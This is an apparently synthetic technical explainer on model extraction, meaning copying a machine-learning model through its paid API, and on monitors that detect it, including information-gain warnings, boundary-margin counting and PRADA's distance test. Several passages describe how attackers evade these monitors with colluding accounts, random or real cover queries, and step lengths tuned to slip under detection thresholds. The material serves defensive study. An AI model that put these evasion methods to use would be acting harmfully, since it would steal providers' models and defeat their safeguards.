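# Detecting model extraction from a client's stream of queries, and how attackers avoid detection

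## Copying a model through its API, and watching a client's queries for it

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by sending it many queries and training a second model on its answers. Companies that sell predictions generally keep the model on their own servers and let customers reach it through an API, an interface that takes an input (such as a photograph, a row of figures or a question) and returns an output, usually for a fee per query. This keeps the model's internals private, but each query and its answer form a labelled training example, and a customer who gathers enough of them can build a rival model. The model behind the API is called the victim model, the copy is the substitute model, and an account that sends queries is a client.

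Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) defined model extraction in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* and carried it out on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, against models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a simple digit classifier on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The paper lists three reasons to copy a model: to avoid paying for predictions, to learn about private training data, and to study a spam or malware filter in order to evade it.

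A provider trying to detect model extraction has little evidence except the queries. A stateful monitor stores a client's past queries and evaluates the whole stream, whereas an ordinary filter evaluates each query separately without storing it.

### How an attack proceeds

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes extraction as a loop with a limit on the number of queries. The attacker first collects some seed inputs, sends them to the victim model and records the answers. The attacker then chooses a design and training settings for the substitute model and trains it on those answers. After that, the attacker repeatedly makes or selects new inputs, sends them to the victim and retrains the substitute on all the answers collected so far, until the queries run out.

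The attacker usually uses the substitute to help choose the next batch, so the loop gets more out of each query than one large batch would. In *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), the partly trained substitute labels all the images that the attacker has not yet sent, and the attacker sends, for instance, those whose labels the substitute is least certain about. Simpler attacks skip this step. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still treats querying the model with an auxiliary dataset, collecting the outputs and training on them as the standard setting.

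Attackers copy a model either to reproduce its behaviour or to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. Researchers measure how closely the copy reproduces the victim's behaviour by agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same label. Adversarial examples are much easier to make with full access to a model, so attackers make them using the copy, or substitute. Many that fool the substitute also fool the victim, which is called transfer.

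A much less accurate copy is enough for the second goal than for the first. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a recogniser of handwritten digits that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them to 94.97% accuracy. Their substitute was only 81.20% accurate, but 84.24% of the adversarial images they built with it fooled MetaMind's model. They trained a second substitute on a set grown from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was 67.00% accurate, and 78.72% of its adversarial images fooled the model. A detector that stops a client from making an accurate copy may therefore still act too late to prevent adversarial attacks.

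### Four families of query

What a monitor can catch depends on where the attacker's inputs come from.

**Random synthetic inputs.** Synthetic queries are inputs that the attacker generates or alters, rather than collects from the world. Random numbers are the easiest to make, and they work very well against simple models. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, turns an input x with d features into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). This can be rearranged as ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant β. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for them exactly. This method needs the API to return precise probabilities. With only class labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for their multiclass models and small neural networks.

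Random inputs mostly fail against larger networks. Papernot and colleagues' substitutes learned nothing from random noise. Pal and colleagues sent 100,000 noise queries to each of several victims and reached 20.56% agreement on handwritten digits and 10.62% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. The method worked better on text, where random strings of words gave them 75.79% agreement with a classifier of film reviews.

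**Perturbed copies of a few real samples.** Papernot's attacker starts with 100 or 150 real inputs and generates the rest from them. For each labelled input x, the attacker computes how the substitute's score for that label changes as each pixel changes (the Jacobian, J) and takes a small step in the direction given by the signs: x′ = x + λ·sgn(J(x)). The model's output varies most in these directions, so the answers there are the most useful for locating the boundaries between classes. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker can also slow the growth by extending only a random subset in the later rounds. Starting from 100 inputs, three ordinary rounds followed by three that each add 400 give a total of 2,000.

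The recipe places many new images at nearly the same distance from their parents. A digit image has 784 pixels, so moving each by λ = 0.1 puts the new image 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its parent, or less if some pixels were already at the limit of their range. Genuine customers do not send hundreds of pairs of images separated by one fixed distance, and *PRADA*'s own detector relies on this difference.

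Some later attacks train a generator to produce inputs instead of using real samples. According to *D-ADD* (2025), several of them search for inputs on which the victim model and the copy disagree most. These attacks need many queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports millions for two prominent ones, compared with thousands for an attack that uses natural images.

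**Natural data from other domains.** Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) showed in *Knockoff Nets* that an attacker can copy a model using existing photographs, without generating or altering any. They trained four victim models, including one that classifies bird species and one that grades eye damage from diabetes, and queried them with photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million varied images. ImageNet's categories overlapped with 1% of the bird classes and none of the eye-disease grades, but the copies still performed well. The same approach produced a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API for as little as $30. A bird classifier has no correct label for a teapot, but the probabilities it returns for a picture of one still carry information about how it distinguishes between classes.

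Pal and colleagues added the active selection described above and used only the victim's top label. With 30,000 public photographs, they reached 98.18% agreement on handwritten digits, 78.36% on CIFAR-10 and 86.71% on traffic signs. With sentences from Wikipedia, they reached 85.96% on a news classifier, compared with 35.50% from 100,000 random strings. They also report that *PRADA*'s detector did not flag these queries, as expected, since no fixed step separates one photograph from the next.

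**Natural data from the victim's own domain.** An attacker copying a chest X-ray classifier would ideally query it with chest X-rays. Pal and colleagues note that such data can be difficult and expensive to get even in small amounts, so much of the research assumes that the attacker has little of it. Some experiments do give the attacker this data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* splits each dataset into 60% for training the victim, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing, so the attacker's queries come from the same source as an honest customer's would. This is the hardest case for any monitor, because the queries have the same content as legitimate use and only their volume or order could reveal the attack. High volume can also be legitimate, since a hospital with a backlog may send 30,000 X-rays in a week.

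### Why a single query reveals little

A filter that checks each query separately could reject a noise image sent to a digit recogniser, but few other queries in the four families look wrong on their own. A perturbed seven is still a seven, with some grey speckle. A teapot is an odd image to send to a bird classifier, but honest users also upload odd images. Single queries are even harder to judge with language models, because extraction queries resemble ordinary use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) found that they draw on encyclopaedia text, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions, all of which honest users send too.

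An attacker's queries differ from a legitimate client's when taken together. Juuti and colleagues observe that extraction takes several queries, which the attacker picks to get as much information as possible. A stateful monitor can therefore look at properties that no single query has, such as the distances between queries, the number of near-duplicates among them, or the difference between their mix of subjects and that of a benign reference, which is a sample of legitimate queries kept for comparison. This requires storage and delays detection. *PRADA*'s detector gives no result until a client has sent about 100 queries. Liu and colleagues make one decision per batch of queries, called a query window, which holds 1,500 queries in their main experiments.

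### Who knows what

The provider sees every query that reaches the API, the account it came from, the order of arrival and the answer returned. It doesn't see the attacker train the substitute model, or any sign of the attacker's intent. It also usually has no examples of the attack it is about to face. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume a defender that has past benign traffic, but neither labelled attack queries nor the program that generates them.

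Papers vary more in what they assume about the attacker. All assume that the attacker cannot see the victim's weights but knows the format of inputs and outputs. In *PRADA*, the attacker also knows the victim's architecture and what its classes mean, and has a few natural samples of each class. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the attacker in *Knockoff Nets* as having no information about the victim's architecture, its training data, the purpose of the API or the meaning of the output classes. Papers may also assume that the attacker knows a monitor is running and shapes queries to evade it; such an attacker is called adaptive.

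Most monitors keep a separate history for each account, which is convenient but lets an attacker with twenty accounts split the queries so that each history contains only a twentieth of them. Monitors can instead pool traffic from many accounts, but this mixes the attack queries with ordinary ones and makes them harder to detect. In tests by Liu and colleagues, windows made up entirely of attack queries always raised an alarm, but only 59.0% did so when attack queries were 5% of the window.

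### The basic measures

Six terms recur in every evaluation.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker budget | The number of queries the attacker can afford | 6,400 for Papernot's attack from 100 hand-drawn digits |
| Embedding | A vector that represents a query, so that similar queries lie close together | Two questions about the dose of one drug get nearby vectors; a question about football gets a distant one |
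| Detection threshold | The score at which a detector raises an alarm | Liu and colleagues set theirs so that 95% of comparisons between two benign batches score below it |
| Detection rate | The share of attacks that raise an alarm | 45 alarms in 50 simulated attacks make 90% |
| False alarm rate | The share of benign cases that raise an alarm | 0.3% of benign windows for Liu and colleagues |
| Detection delay | The number of queries, or the time, that passes before the alarm | An alarm at query 1,500 of 6,400 is a delay of 1,500 queries |

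When a higher score means a more suspicious client, lowering the threshold raises the detection rate and shortens the delay before detection, but also raises the false alarm rate. A detection rate is nearly useless without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every client catches every attacker.

Interpreting a false alarm rate requires knowing its unit. If 0.3% of benign windows raise an alarm and the windows are independent, a customer who sends 100 windows has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Juuti and colleagues count false alarms over chunks of 50 queries, one-thirtieth the size of Liu's windows, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

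A detection delay has to be judged against what the attacker has learned by then. In *PRADA*, a carefully trained substitute agreed with a digit recogniser on 82.9% of test images after 100 queries, all of them natural seed images (ten per class), before any synthetic queries were sent. On traffic signs, ten seeds per class meant 430 queries, and agreement was 32.0%. An alarm soon after the seed queries would therefore come late for the digit recogniser but early for the traffic-sign model.

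Price does little to limit an attacker's query budget. In 2016 Google's minimum price for predictions from a customer's model was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, 6,400 queries cost $3.20. Providers of large language models charge by length, and querying those models can cost far more. For small classifiers, though, the main limit may well be the number of queries that a monitor lets through.

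Five kinds of evidence bear on whether monitors work. The most common is experiments with simulated clients, which can show that a score separates a known attack from an idealised customer. The benign clients in *PRADA*, for example, sent 6,000 images drawn at random from a dataset, but few paying customers query a model that way. Tests on text queries show whether methods built for images also work for language models. Replays of real chat logs measure false alarms on real queries, though the logs may contain some extraction. Tests against adaptive attackers measure how much extra effort evasion takes, but only for the evasions the testers thought of. Theory can prove how many queries any monitor would need, under assumptions that live traffic may not meet.

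## Estimating how much a client has learned: information-gain warnings for decision trees

One way to estimate how much a client has learned is to train a model on the answers the client has received and measure how good it is. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor based on this idea. In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a company hosts customers' models and sells access to them. The hosting company runs the monitor, which gives each client an extraction status, a percentage that estimates how much of the model the client could already reproduce. The model's owner gets a warning when a client's status passes a threshold the owner has chosen.

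Kesarwani and colleagues worked with decision trees, which classify an input by a chain of simple tests, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds 40,000. Each result sends the input down a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. If every test compares one number with a cut-off, each leaf corresponds to a box in the space of possible inputs, and copying the tree means finding the sides of all the boxes.

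Tramèr and colleagues did this on BigML with a method they call path-finding. BigML returned a confidence score with each label, and different leaves often have different scores, so an attacker can use the score to tell which leaf an input reached. Suppose the attacker's first input has a size of 50, on a scale from 0 to 100. If queries with sizes 0 and 100 land in other leaves, the first leaf's box has one end between 0 and 50 and the other between 50 and 100. The attacker repeatedly halves these intervals and finds the ends at 40 and 60. The attacker does the same for every other feature, then starts again from an input in each new leaf. A provider can hinder the attack by withholding the scores. *BarkBeetle* (2025), which copies trees by inducing hardware faults, lists this dependence on detailed answers among the weaknesses of earlier attacks.

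### Scoring a client by information gain

The monitor's first score needs a validation set, a sample of labelled records that the owner supplies and that resembles the training data. Entropy measures how mixed the labels in such a set S are. If a share pᵢ of the records belongs to class i, then

Entropy(S) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The result is 0 when all records have one label and 1 bit when two classes are equally common. The monitor trains its own tree Tᵤ on the queries and answers of client u, and runs the validation records through it. Each leaf l receives a subset S_l. The information gain of the tree is the drop in entropy that this sorting achieves:

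IG(S, Tᵤ) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|S_l| / |S|) · Entropy(S_l).

The monitor computes the same quantity for the owner's tree, T_O, and divides:

extraction status = 100 × IG(S, Tᵤ) / IG(S, T_O).

For example, a validation set of ten records, five per class, has an entropy of 1 bit. The client's tree sends six records to one leaf, five of one class and one of the other, and the remaining four to a leaf that holds a single class. The mixed leaf has an entropy of 0.65 bits and the pure leaf has none, so the weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits and the gain is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits. If the owner's tree separates the classes perfectly, its gain is 1 bit and the client's extraction status is 61%.

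This client's tree labels nine of the ten records correctly, so its status is 61% when its accuracy is 90%. An owner who read the status as accuracy and set the threshold at 90% would get the warning far too late. Kesarwani and colleagues show that gain and accuracy rise together as a tree gets more training data, but the two scales differ.

Information gain also tends to be higher for trees with more leaves. A tree with more leaves than there are validation records may put almost every record in its own leaf, where the entropy is zero even if the leaf's label is wrong. One tree in the experiments predicts how people like their steak from 412 survey records. The validation sets held 5–10% of the data, or about 20 to 40 records, while the tree that Tramèr and colleagues attacked for this survey had 193 leaves. A client's tree of similar size could score well on so few records without having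 learned much. The paper includes a partial safeguard, in which the owner trains a tree on the validation set alone and measures its gain on the full training data, as a share of that data's entropy. If the validation set is too small, this gain should be low, and the monitor can then assign less confidence to its warnings.

### Scoring a client by coverage

To compute the information-gain score, the monitor must store every query and retrain a tree for every client as queries arrive. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore propose another score that takes less storage and computation, which measures how much of the input space a client has explored. For each leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor keeps the lowest and highest value of each feature among the client's queries that reached the leaf. For a tree with 159 leaves and 7 features, the monitor stores 2,226 numbers per client, however many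 queries the client sends.

Those ranges define a box inside the leaf, and its volume is the product of their widths. For each class, the monitor adds up the volumes of the boxes in all its leaves and divides by the volume that the class occupies in the owner's tree. It then averages the results, weighting each class by its share of the training data. Suppose a tree has two features and two classes. The class "approve" makes up 60% of the training data and has one leaf, 40 units by 50. The client's queries there span 20 units by 30, so they cover 600 of 2,000, or 30%. If the client has covered 10% of the other class, the status is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%.

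For a decision tree, the smallest box around a client's queries that reach a leaf is a fair measure of what the client knows about that leaf. The leaf is itself a box, so every input inside the smaller box must reach it too. A client who can tell the leaves apart therefore knows the label everywhere in the smaller box, including at points never queried. When a path-finding attacker finishes a leaf, the smaller box covers nearly all of the leaf's volume, because the search goes to both ends of the leaf in every feature.

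Random queries cover much less of a leaf's volume when there are many features. Nine random inputs in one leaf span on average 80% of its width in each feature, so they cover 64% of its volume with two features but only 0.8¹², about 7%, with twelve. The score also leaves out categorical features, such as a US state or a colour, which have no width.

### Finding clients who work together

An attacker with several accounts can keep each one's status low. The monitor can compute a joint status by pooling the queries of a group, but it can't try every group, because there are more than 8 trillion ways to choose five clients out of 1,000. Kesarwani and colleagues use a greedy search. The monitor starts with the client who has the highest status, adds the client whose queries raise the joint status most, and repeats this until the group reaches the chosen size. For five clients out of 1,000, this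 requires building 4,990 trees.

They tested joint scoring with ten simulated clients who all ran the path-finding attack at once. In one test, after 1,000 queries from each client, the coverage status was 28% for the best single client, 51% for the best three together and 69% for the best five. A threshold of 60% would have flagged the best five as a group but no single client. Because every client in this test was an attacker, it does not show whether the search can pick out a few colluders among many honest accounts. The greedy search can miss a group whose queries are valuable only in combination. It also returns the clients who jointly know the most, whether or not they are working together, and among thousands of honest clients some group of five will cover much of the model.

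### How well the scores followed the copies

The main experiments used four trees on BigML, which predicted a US state from tax records, a person's happiness from a social survey, whether Gmail would mark an email as important, and the steak preference mentioned earlier. Simulated attackers sent either random queries or path-finding queries. Kesarwani and colleagues compared the status with how often the attacker's predictions matched those of the owner's tree on test data.

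Against path-finding, the information-gain status started well above the attacker's agreement and moved closer to it as queries accumulated. The status was higher early on because the monitor's tree learns from all the answers, while the path-finding attacker uses them only to recover one leaf's rules at a time. The higher figure is arguably the better estimate, since the attacker could have trained a tree on the same answers. Sometimes the status was lower than the attacker's agreement. Path-finding queries are distributed differently from the training data, which could make the monitor's tree less accurate on the test data but does not affect the attacker's exact rules.

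The coverage status followed agreement more closely for both kinds of attack. It was missing for one of the four trees, which had several categorical features.

These results show that the scores measure learning reasonably well on trees of this kind, but they provide little evidence about detection. The paper doesn't recommend a threshold or simulate honest clients, so it gives no detection rate or false alarm rate.

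### Honest clients who learn a lot

A lender who sends 50,000 genuine loan applications to a credit model collects much the same information as an attacker would, so the monitor should give both a high status. Both warnings are right in a sense, because either client could build a copy. But an owner who cuts off the lender loses a good customer, and since attackers are rare among paying clients, cases like the lender's could outnumber them. Juuti and colleagues object that nobody had measured the false alarm rate of coverage monitoring, and that it might be high because legitimate clients also explore large areas of the input space.

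Kesarwani and colleagues mention other uses for the status that avoid the objection because they don't require guessing what the client intends. An owner could charge more per query as a client's status rises, or use the status to decide how to price the model within a subscription.

Padding the stream with extra queries does not help an attacker who knows about the scores. Under the coverage score, an extra query can widen the explored ranges but never narrow them. Under the information-gain score, each extra query gives the monitor's tree another correctly answered example. To keep the scores low, the attacker has to learn less from the queries or get information from another source. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suggests, without testing this, that an informed attacker could choose queries with lower information gain and keep to a limited part of the feature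 space. The copy would probably be less accurate as a result. Information from another source seems the more serious problem, because the monitor's tree starts untrained while an attacker may already have labelled data. In that case the copy will be better than the status implies.

### Counting queries near the boundaries

Quiring, Arp and Rieck also monitored decision trees in *Fraternal Twins* (2017), published in 2018 as *Forgotten Siblings*, but they looked for traces of the attacker's search. They borrowed the idea from digital watermarking, which hides a pattern in an image to mark its owner. Someone who wants to remove a watermark may query a detector repeatedly to find the point at which it stops recognising the pattern, and watermark detectors can expose this by counting queries close to that point. Path-finding likewise sends many queries close to the sides of the leaves.

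The monitor draws a margin just inside the boundaries of each leaf's region. The margin is wide where training data are scarce and narrow where they are plentiful, so that honest queries seldom fall in it. For each leaf, the monitor computes the fraction of queries that fall in the margin, then averages these fractions over the leaves. An average above 0.3 raises the alarm. Simulated honest clients sent the half of each data set not used to train the tree, and their final averages never exceeded 0.2.

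Quiring and colleagues ran the path-finding attack on five small public data sets, first without the monitor and then with a monitor that blocked the client when the alarm went off. In a third run, the attacker hid each attack query among 40 cover queries with random values.

| Data set | Average leaves | Queries for a full copy, no monitor | Queries before the block | Leaves copied by then | Queries sent, with cover queries | Leaves copied, with cover queries |
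|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% | 4,412 | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% | 15,156 | 46% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% | 8,974 | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% | 86,354 | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% | 37,406 | 11% |

The alarm came early in the attack for every tree except the tiny Iris tree. Random cover queries helped the attacker only on some trees, because the attacker has to lower the ratio in nearly every leaf without knowing where the leaves are. Repeating one harmless query lowers it in only one leaf.

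Real records hide attack queries better. An attacker who knew 10% of the training records and sent 40 of them with each attack query copied between 29% and 76% of the leaves. With half of the records, the attacker copied every tree completely. For the wine tree, sending 40 cover queries with each of the 9,615 attack queries makes about 394,000 queries, which would have cost only $197 at Google's minimum price in 2016. The honest clients were also unlikely to set off the alarm, because their records came from the same data sets as the margins. A lender who consults a model only about borderline applicants would send many queries close to the boundaries and might well set it off.

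### Beyond trees

Juuti and colleagues argue that neither monitor carries over to neural networks or to inputs with many features, because both rely on classes with simple, straight boundaries. The argument is convincing for the coverage score and the margins. A network's classes are not boxes, so points between two inputs with the same label may have a different label. B4B, a later defence, measures coverage in an embedding space instead.

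The information-gain approach depends less on the shape of the boundaries, since it needs only the client's queries, the answers and a model the monitor can train on them. The 2017 preprint of *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* left neural networks to future work, but the 2018 conference version reports results for both networks and trees. The computation required is more likely to be an obstacle. Retraining a small tree for each client is quick, but retraining an image classifier for each client, and thousands more for the group search, could cost the provider more than the extraction costs the attacker.

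## Testing the distances between a client's queries: PRADA

PRADA (Juuti et al., preprint 2018, published 2019) measures how far apart a client's queries are and raises an alarm when the distances form a pattern that honest use should not produce. It trains no models and assumes nothing about the shape of the victim's classes, so it avoids the obstacles that keep the decision-tree monitors from working on large neural networks.

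Perturbation attacks produce such a pattern because many of their images lie a fixed distance from an earlier one. The distances between a customer's own photographs vary much more. Most are moderate, and a few are very short or very long.

### From queries to a list of distances

When a client sends an image, the victim model predicts its class. For each class, the monitor keeps a collection of the client's earlier images. It computes the distance from the new image to every image in the predicted class's collection. For images, Juuti and colleagues used the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. The monitor adds the smallest distance to a list, D, which covers all classes and the client's whole history. The first image of a class adds no distance because there is no earlier image to compare it with.

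Storing every image would take too much memory, so the collection, called the growing set, accepts a new image only if its smallest distance exceeds a threshold for that class. This threshold is the mean of the distances recorded when earlier images joined the set, minus one standard deviation, and it never falls. Suppose a client's first picture of a seven joins the set with a recorded distance of 0. The second is 9 away from the first and the third is 8 away from its nearest neighbour, so both join. The recorded distances 0, 9 and 8 have a mean of 5.7 and a standard deviation of 4.0, which gives a threshold of about 1.6. A fourth seven that is 1.2 away from its nearest neighbour does not join the set, but its distance still goes into D.

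### Testing the shape of the list

Once D holds more than 100 distances, the monitor tests it after every query. It first drops outliers, which are distances more than three standard deviations from the mean. In a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, 99.7% of values lie within that range, so an honest client's list should lose very little. The monitor then computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how closely a set of values follows a normal distribution:

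W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the aᵢ are fixed weights that depend on the average sorted values of a normal sample of the same size. The numerator estimates the spread of the distances assuming they are normally distributed, and the denominator measures their actual spread. W is close to 1 when the two agree and falls as the distances depart from a normal distribution. PRADA raises an alarm when W is below the detection threshold, δ. Juuti and colleagues also tried two other normality tests and chose this one because its values differed most between honest and attack queries.

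Ten distances are far too few for the real detector but enough to show the calculation. For ten values, the numerator uses five differences: the largest minus the smallest, the second largest minus the second smallest, and so on. These are multiplied by the weights 0.5739, 0.3291, 0.2141, 0.1224 and 0.0399, in that order.

- **An honest client** has the distances 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14. The differences are 10, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the weighted sum is 8.81. Its square is 77.7. The squared deviations from the mean of 9 add up to 78, so W = 77.7/78 = 0.996.
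- **A perturbation attacker** has the distances 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 8, 9 and 12. The seven threes are perturbed images one step from their parents, and the other three distances come from real seed images. The differences are 9, 6, 5, 0 and 0, and the weighted sum is 8.21. Its square is 67.4. The squared deviations from the mean of 5 add up to 102, so W = 67.4/102 = 0.66.

With a threshold of 0.95, only the second client would set off the alarm.

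Statisticians usually convert W into a p-value, which accounts for sample size, but PRADA compares W itself with a fixed threshold. This is sensible for long streams, because with thousands of distances a test based on the p-value would flag almost any real client for a slight departure from normality. However, W is noisier for short lists, so chance alone causes some false alarms just after testing starts. By the usual approximation, about one in 250 truly normal lists of 100 values has a W below 0.96.

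To choose δ, Juuti and colleagues suggest that the provider watch the API for a training period in which all queries are known to come from honest clients, then set δ to the highest value that raises no false alarm.

### Are honest distances really normal?

PRADA is based on a geometric result that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, is close to normally distributed. Model inputs usually have a limited range, so they also lie in a bounded space. Juuti and colleagues therefore expected the distances between an honest client's queries to be nearly normal. They expected an attacker's distances to differ because an attacker mixes real and synthetic images and controls how far apart the synthetic ones are.

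The geometric result doesn't quite apply to PRADA because it concerns the distance between two random points, while D holds the distance from each new point to the nearest of many stored points. That distance tends to shrink as more points are stored. Whether the distances in D are close to normally distributed depends on the data, so the assumption needs testing on real images.

The original tests mostly support it. Across 200 queries to a digit recogniser and 600 to a traffic-sign recogniser, the distances between honest clients' queries roughly formed a bell curve, while the distribution for attackers had tall spikes.

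PRADA did worse in later tests on harder images. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021), in *HODA*, tested it on networks that classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They simulated 10,000 honest clients, who sent random images from the victim's own test data, and 10,000 attackers for each attack. For CIFAR-100, with 500 queries per client, about one honest client in 10,000 raised an alarm at their threshold of only 0.550, and PRADA caught none of the attackers. With 1,000 queries, the threshold was 0.953, and PRADA caught 67.3% and 73.5% of the attackers in two perturbation attacks.

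The number of classes probably explains the slow start. Five hundred queries spread over 100 classes give about five images per class, so PRADA can compare each new image with only a few earlier ones, and the smallest distance depends heavily on how many there are. PRADA's fixed minimum of 100 distances suits a model with ten classes much better than one with hundreds.

### How many queries passed before the alarm

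Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two networks they had trained themselves. One recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a public set in ten classes, and the other recognised German traffic signs from GTSRB, a public set in 43 classes. They ran four attacks:

- **Tramèr's line search** sends images of random pixels, then searches between earlier queries for points close to the boundaries between classes.
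- **Papernot's attack** perturbs real images in small steps, as described earlier.
- **T-RND**, which Juuti and colleagues designed, pushes each image towards a randomly chosen class. It uses larger steps, of up to 64 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel.
- **COLOR**, also theirs, shifts each colour channel of an image by a random amount. They ran it only against the traffic-sign model.

The last three attacks began with real seed images, 100 for digits and 430 for signs.

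Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 honest clients, 15 for each model, and each client sent 6,000 images. For each model, five clients sent images from the model's own data set, and five sent images from a similar one (digits from the US Postal Service or Belgian traffic signs). The remaining five sent images of random pixels, to test whether PRADA depends on any particular kind of data. The researchers also replayed sequences of road-sign photographs, discussed below.

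| | Digits, δ = 0.95 | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Signs, δ = 0.87 | Signs, δ = 0.90 | Signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot's attack | 120 | 120 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| T-RND | 140 | 130 | missed | missed | 440 |
| COLOR | not run | not run | 550 | 480 | 440 |
| Line search | 5,560 | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| False alarm rate (chunks of 50 queries) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1%, without the photo sequences |

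The first four rows give the number of queries an attacker had sent when the alarm went off. The false alarm rates are based on few clients. Even if none of a model's 15 honest clients triggers an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

On the digit model, PRADA detected perturbation attacks almost as early as it could. It needs more than 100 distances before it can raise an alarm, and the first image of each class adds none, so the earliest possible alarm is at about query 111. The alarms came 9 to 29 queries after that, when the attackers had only just begun to send synthetic images.

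The alarm still comes late if the attacker wants an accurate copy of the digit model. The T-RND attacker's copy reached 82.9% agreement from the seed images alone, and the full attack of 102,400 queries raised agreement to only 97.9%. Blocking the client at query 130 would do more to prevent targeted adversarial examples, which make the victim choose a particular wrong class. Only 6.5% of them fooled the victim after the seeds, compared with 39.3% after the full attack. In Papernot's attack, the copy is trained less carefully and reached only 40.0% agreement after the seeds, so the alarm would prevent most of that attack's gains.

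For traffic signs, an early alarm would prevent more. With T-RND, the success rate of targeted adversarial examples rose from 16.9% after the seed queries to 84.8% after the full attack. But an alarm after the seed queries would come too late to prevent untargeted adversarial examples, which only have to cause some mistake. With five real images per class (215 queries), 91% of untargeted examples already fooled the traffic-sign model.

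#### Random inputs

PRADA detected the line-search attack thousands of queries later because the attack's first 5,000 queries were random images. PRADA raised no alarm for honest clients who sent random images, so it could not flag an attacker who sent the same kind. It raised the alarm only after the line search began, 20 queries into that stage on signs and 560 on digits.

This delay does little harm for large networks. Even after about 100,000 queries, the line-search copies reached only 6.3% agreement on digits and 0.2% on signs. The same weakness would matter more for a simple model, because about 785 random queries are enough to copy a yes-or-no logistic regression on 784-pixel images if the API returns precise probabilities. The distances between those queries would resemble the distances between the honest random clients' queries, so PRADA would probably miss the whole attack. Juuti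 and colleagues did not test this case.

#### Steps as long as natural distances

PRADA missed T-RND on traffic signs at the two lower thresholds because the attack's steps were about as long as the natural distances between photographs of signs. Its spike therefore fell inside the bell curve of an honest client's distances. For example, the ten distances 4, 6, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 12 and 14 include six nines, but these are in the middle of the list, and W is 0.875. This is just above the lowest threshold for signs, whereas the spike of threes in the earlier example gave a W of 0.66.

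An attacker could choose a step length that avoids detection, but this may produce a worse copy of the model. The attacker could also add cover queries, though Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten times as many cover queries as attack queries.

### Photographs of one road sign

A self-driving car photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches, and may send every picture to the model. Juuti and colleagues simulated such a client with 207 sequences from GTSRB, each containing 30 photographs of one sign taken from progressively closer. They sent all 6,210 pictures to the model five times, with the sequences in a different order each time.

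Pictures of the same sign are close to one another, while pictures from different sequences are much further apart. The distances are therefore more scattered than a normal distribution would produce, so W is low. This client is honest, but its queries resemble those of a perturbation attack, which sends many near-copies of a few originals.

With δ at 0.94, these clients raised many false alarms. Only a threshold of 0.87 avoided false alarms for every honest client of the traffic-sign model, but at that threshold PRADA missed the T-RND attack entirely. A provider whose customers send unrelated photographs of signs could use 0.94 and catch all four attacks, but one that serves carmakers would have to accept either the false alarms or the missed attack. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every deployment. Other honest clients who send near-copies, such as successive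 frames of a video, would probably cause the same problem.

### Memory and computing time

The growing sets use most of the memory. On average, a digit image takes 561 bytes and a traffic sign 9.3 kilobytes.

| Client | Images stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Digit attacker, up to the alarm | 98 | 55 kB |
| Sign attacker, up to the alarm | 343 | 3.2 MB |
| Honest client, 6,000 MNIST digits | 3,374 | 1.9 MB |
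| Honest client, 6,000 Postal Service digits | 1,804 | 1.0 MB |
| Honest client, 6,000 GTSRB signs | 3,025 | 28.1 MB |
| Honest client, 6,000 Belgian signs | 3,254 | 30.2 MB |

PRADA needs more memory for honest clients than for attackers, because no alarm stops the honest clients' queries. The set of images it stores for each client grows more slowly as more queries arrive, because more of the new images are close to stored ones. Juuti and colleagues estimate that a few hundred simultaneous clients would need a few gigabytes in total, which is reasonable for a cloud server.

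Larger images would raise this estimate. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, takes about 150 kilobytes at one byte per colour value. Storing 3,000 of them would take about 450 megabytes per client, or 135 gigabytes for 300 clients.

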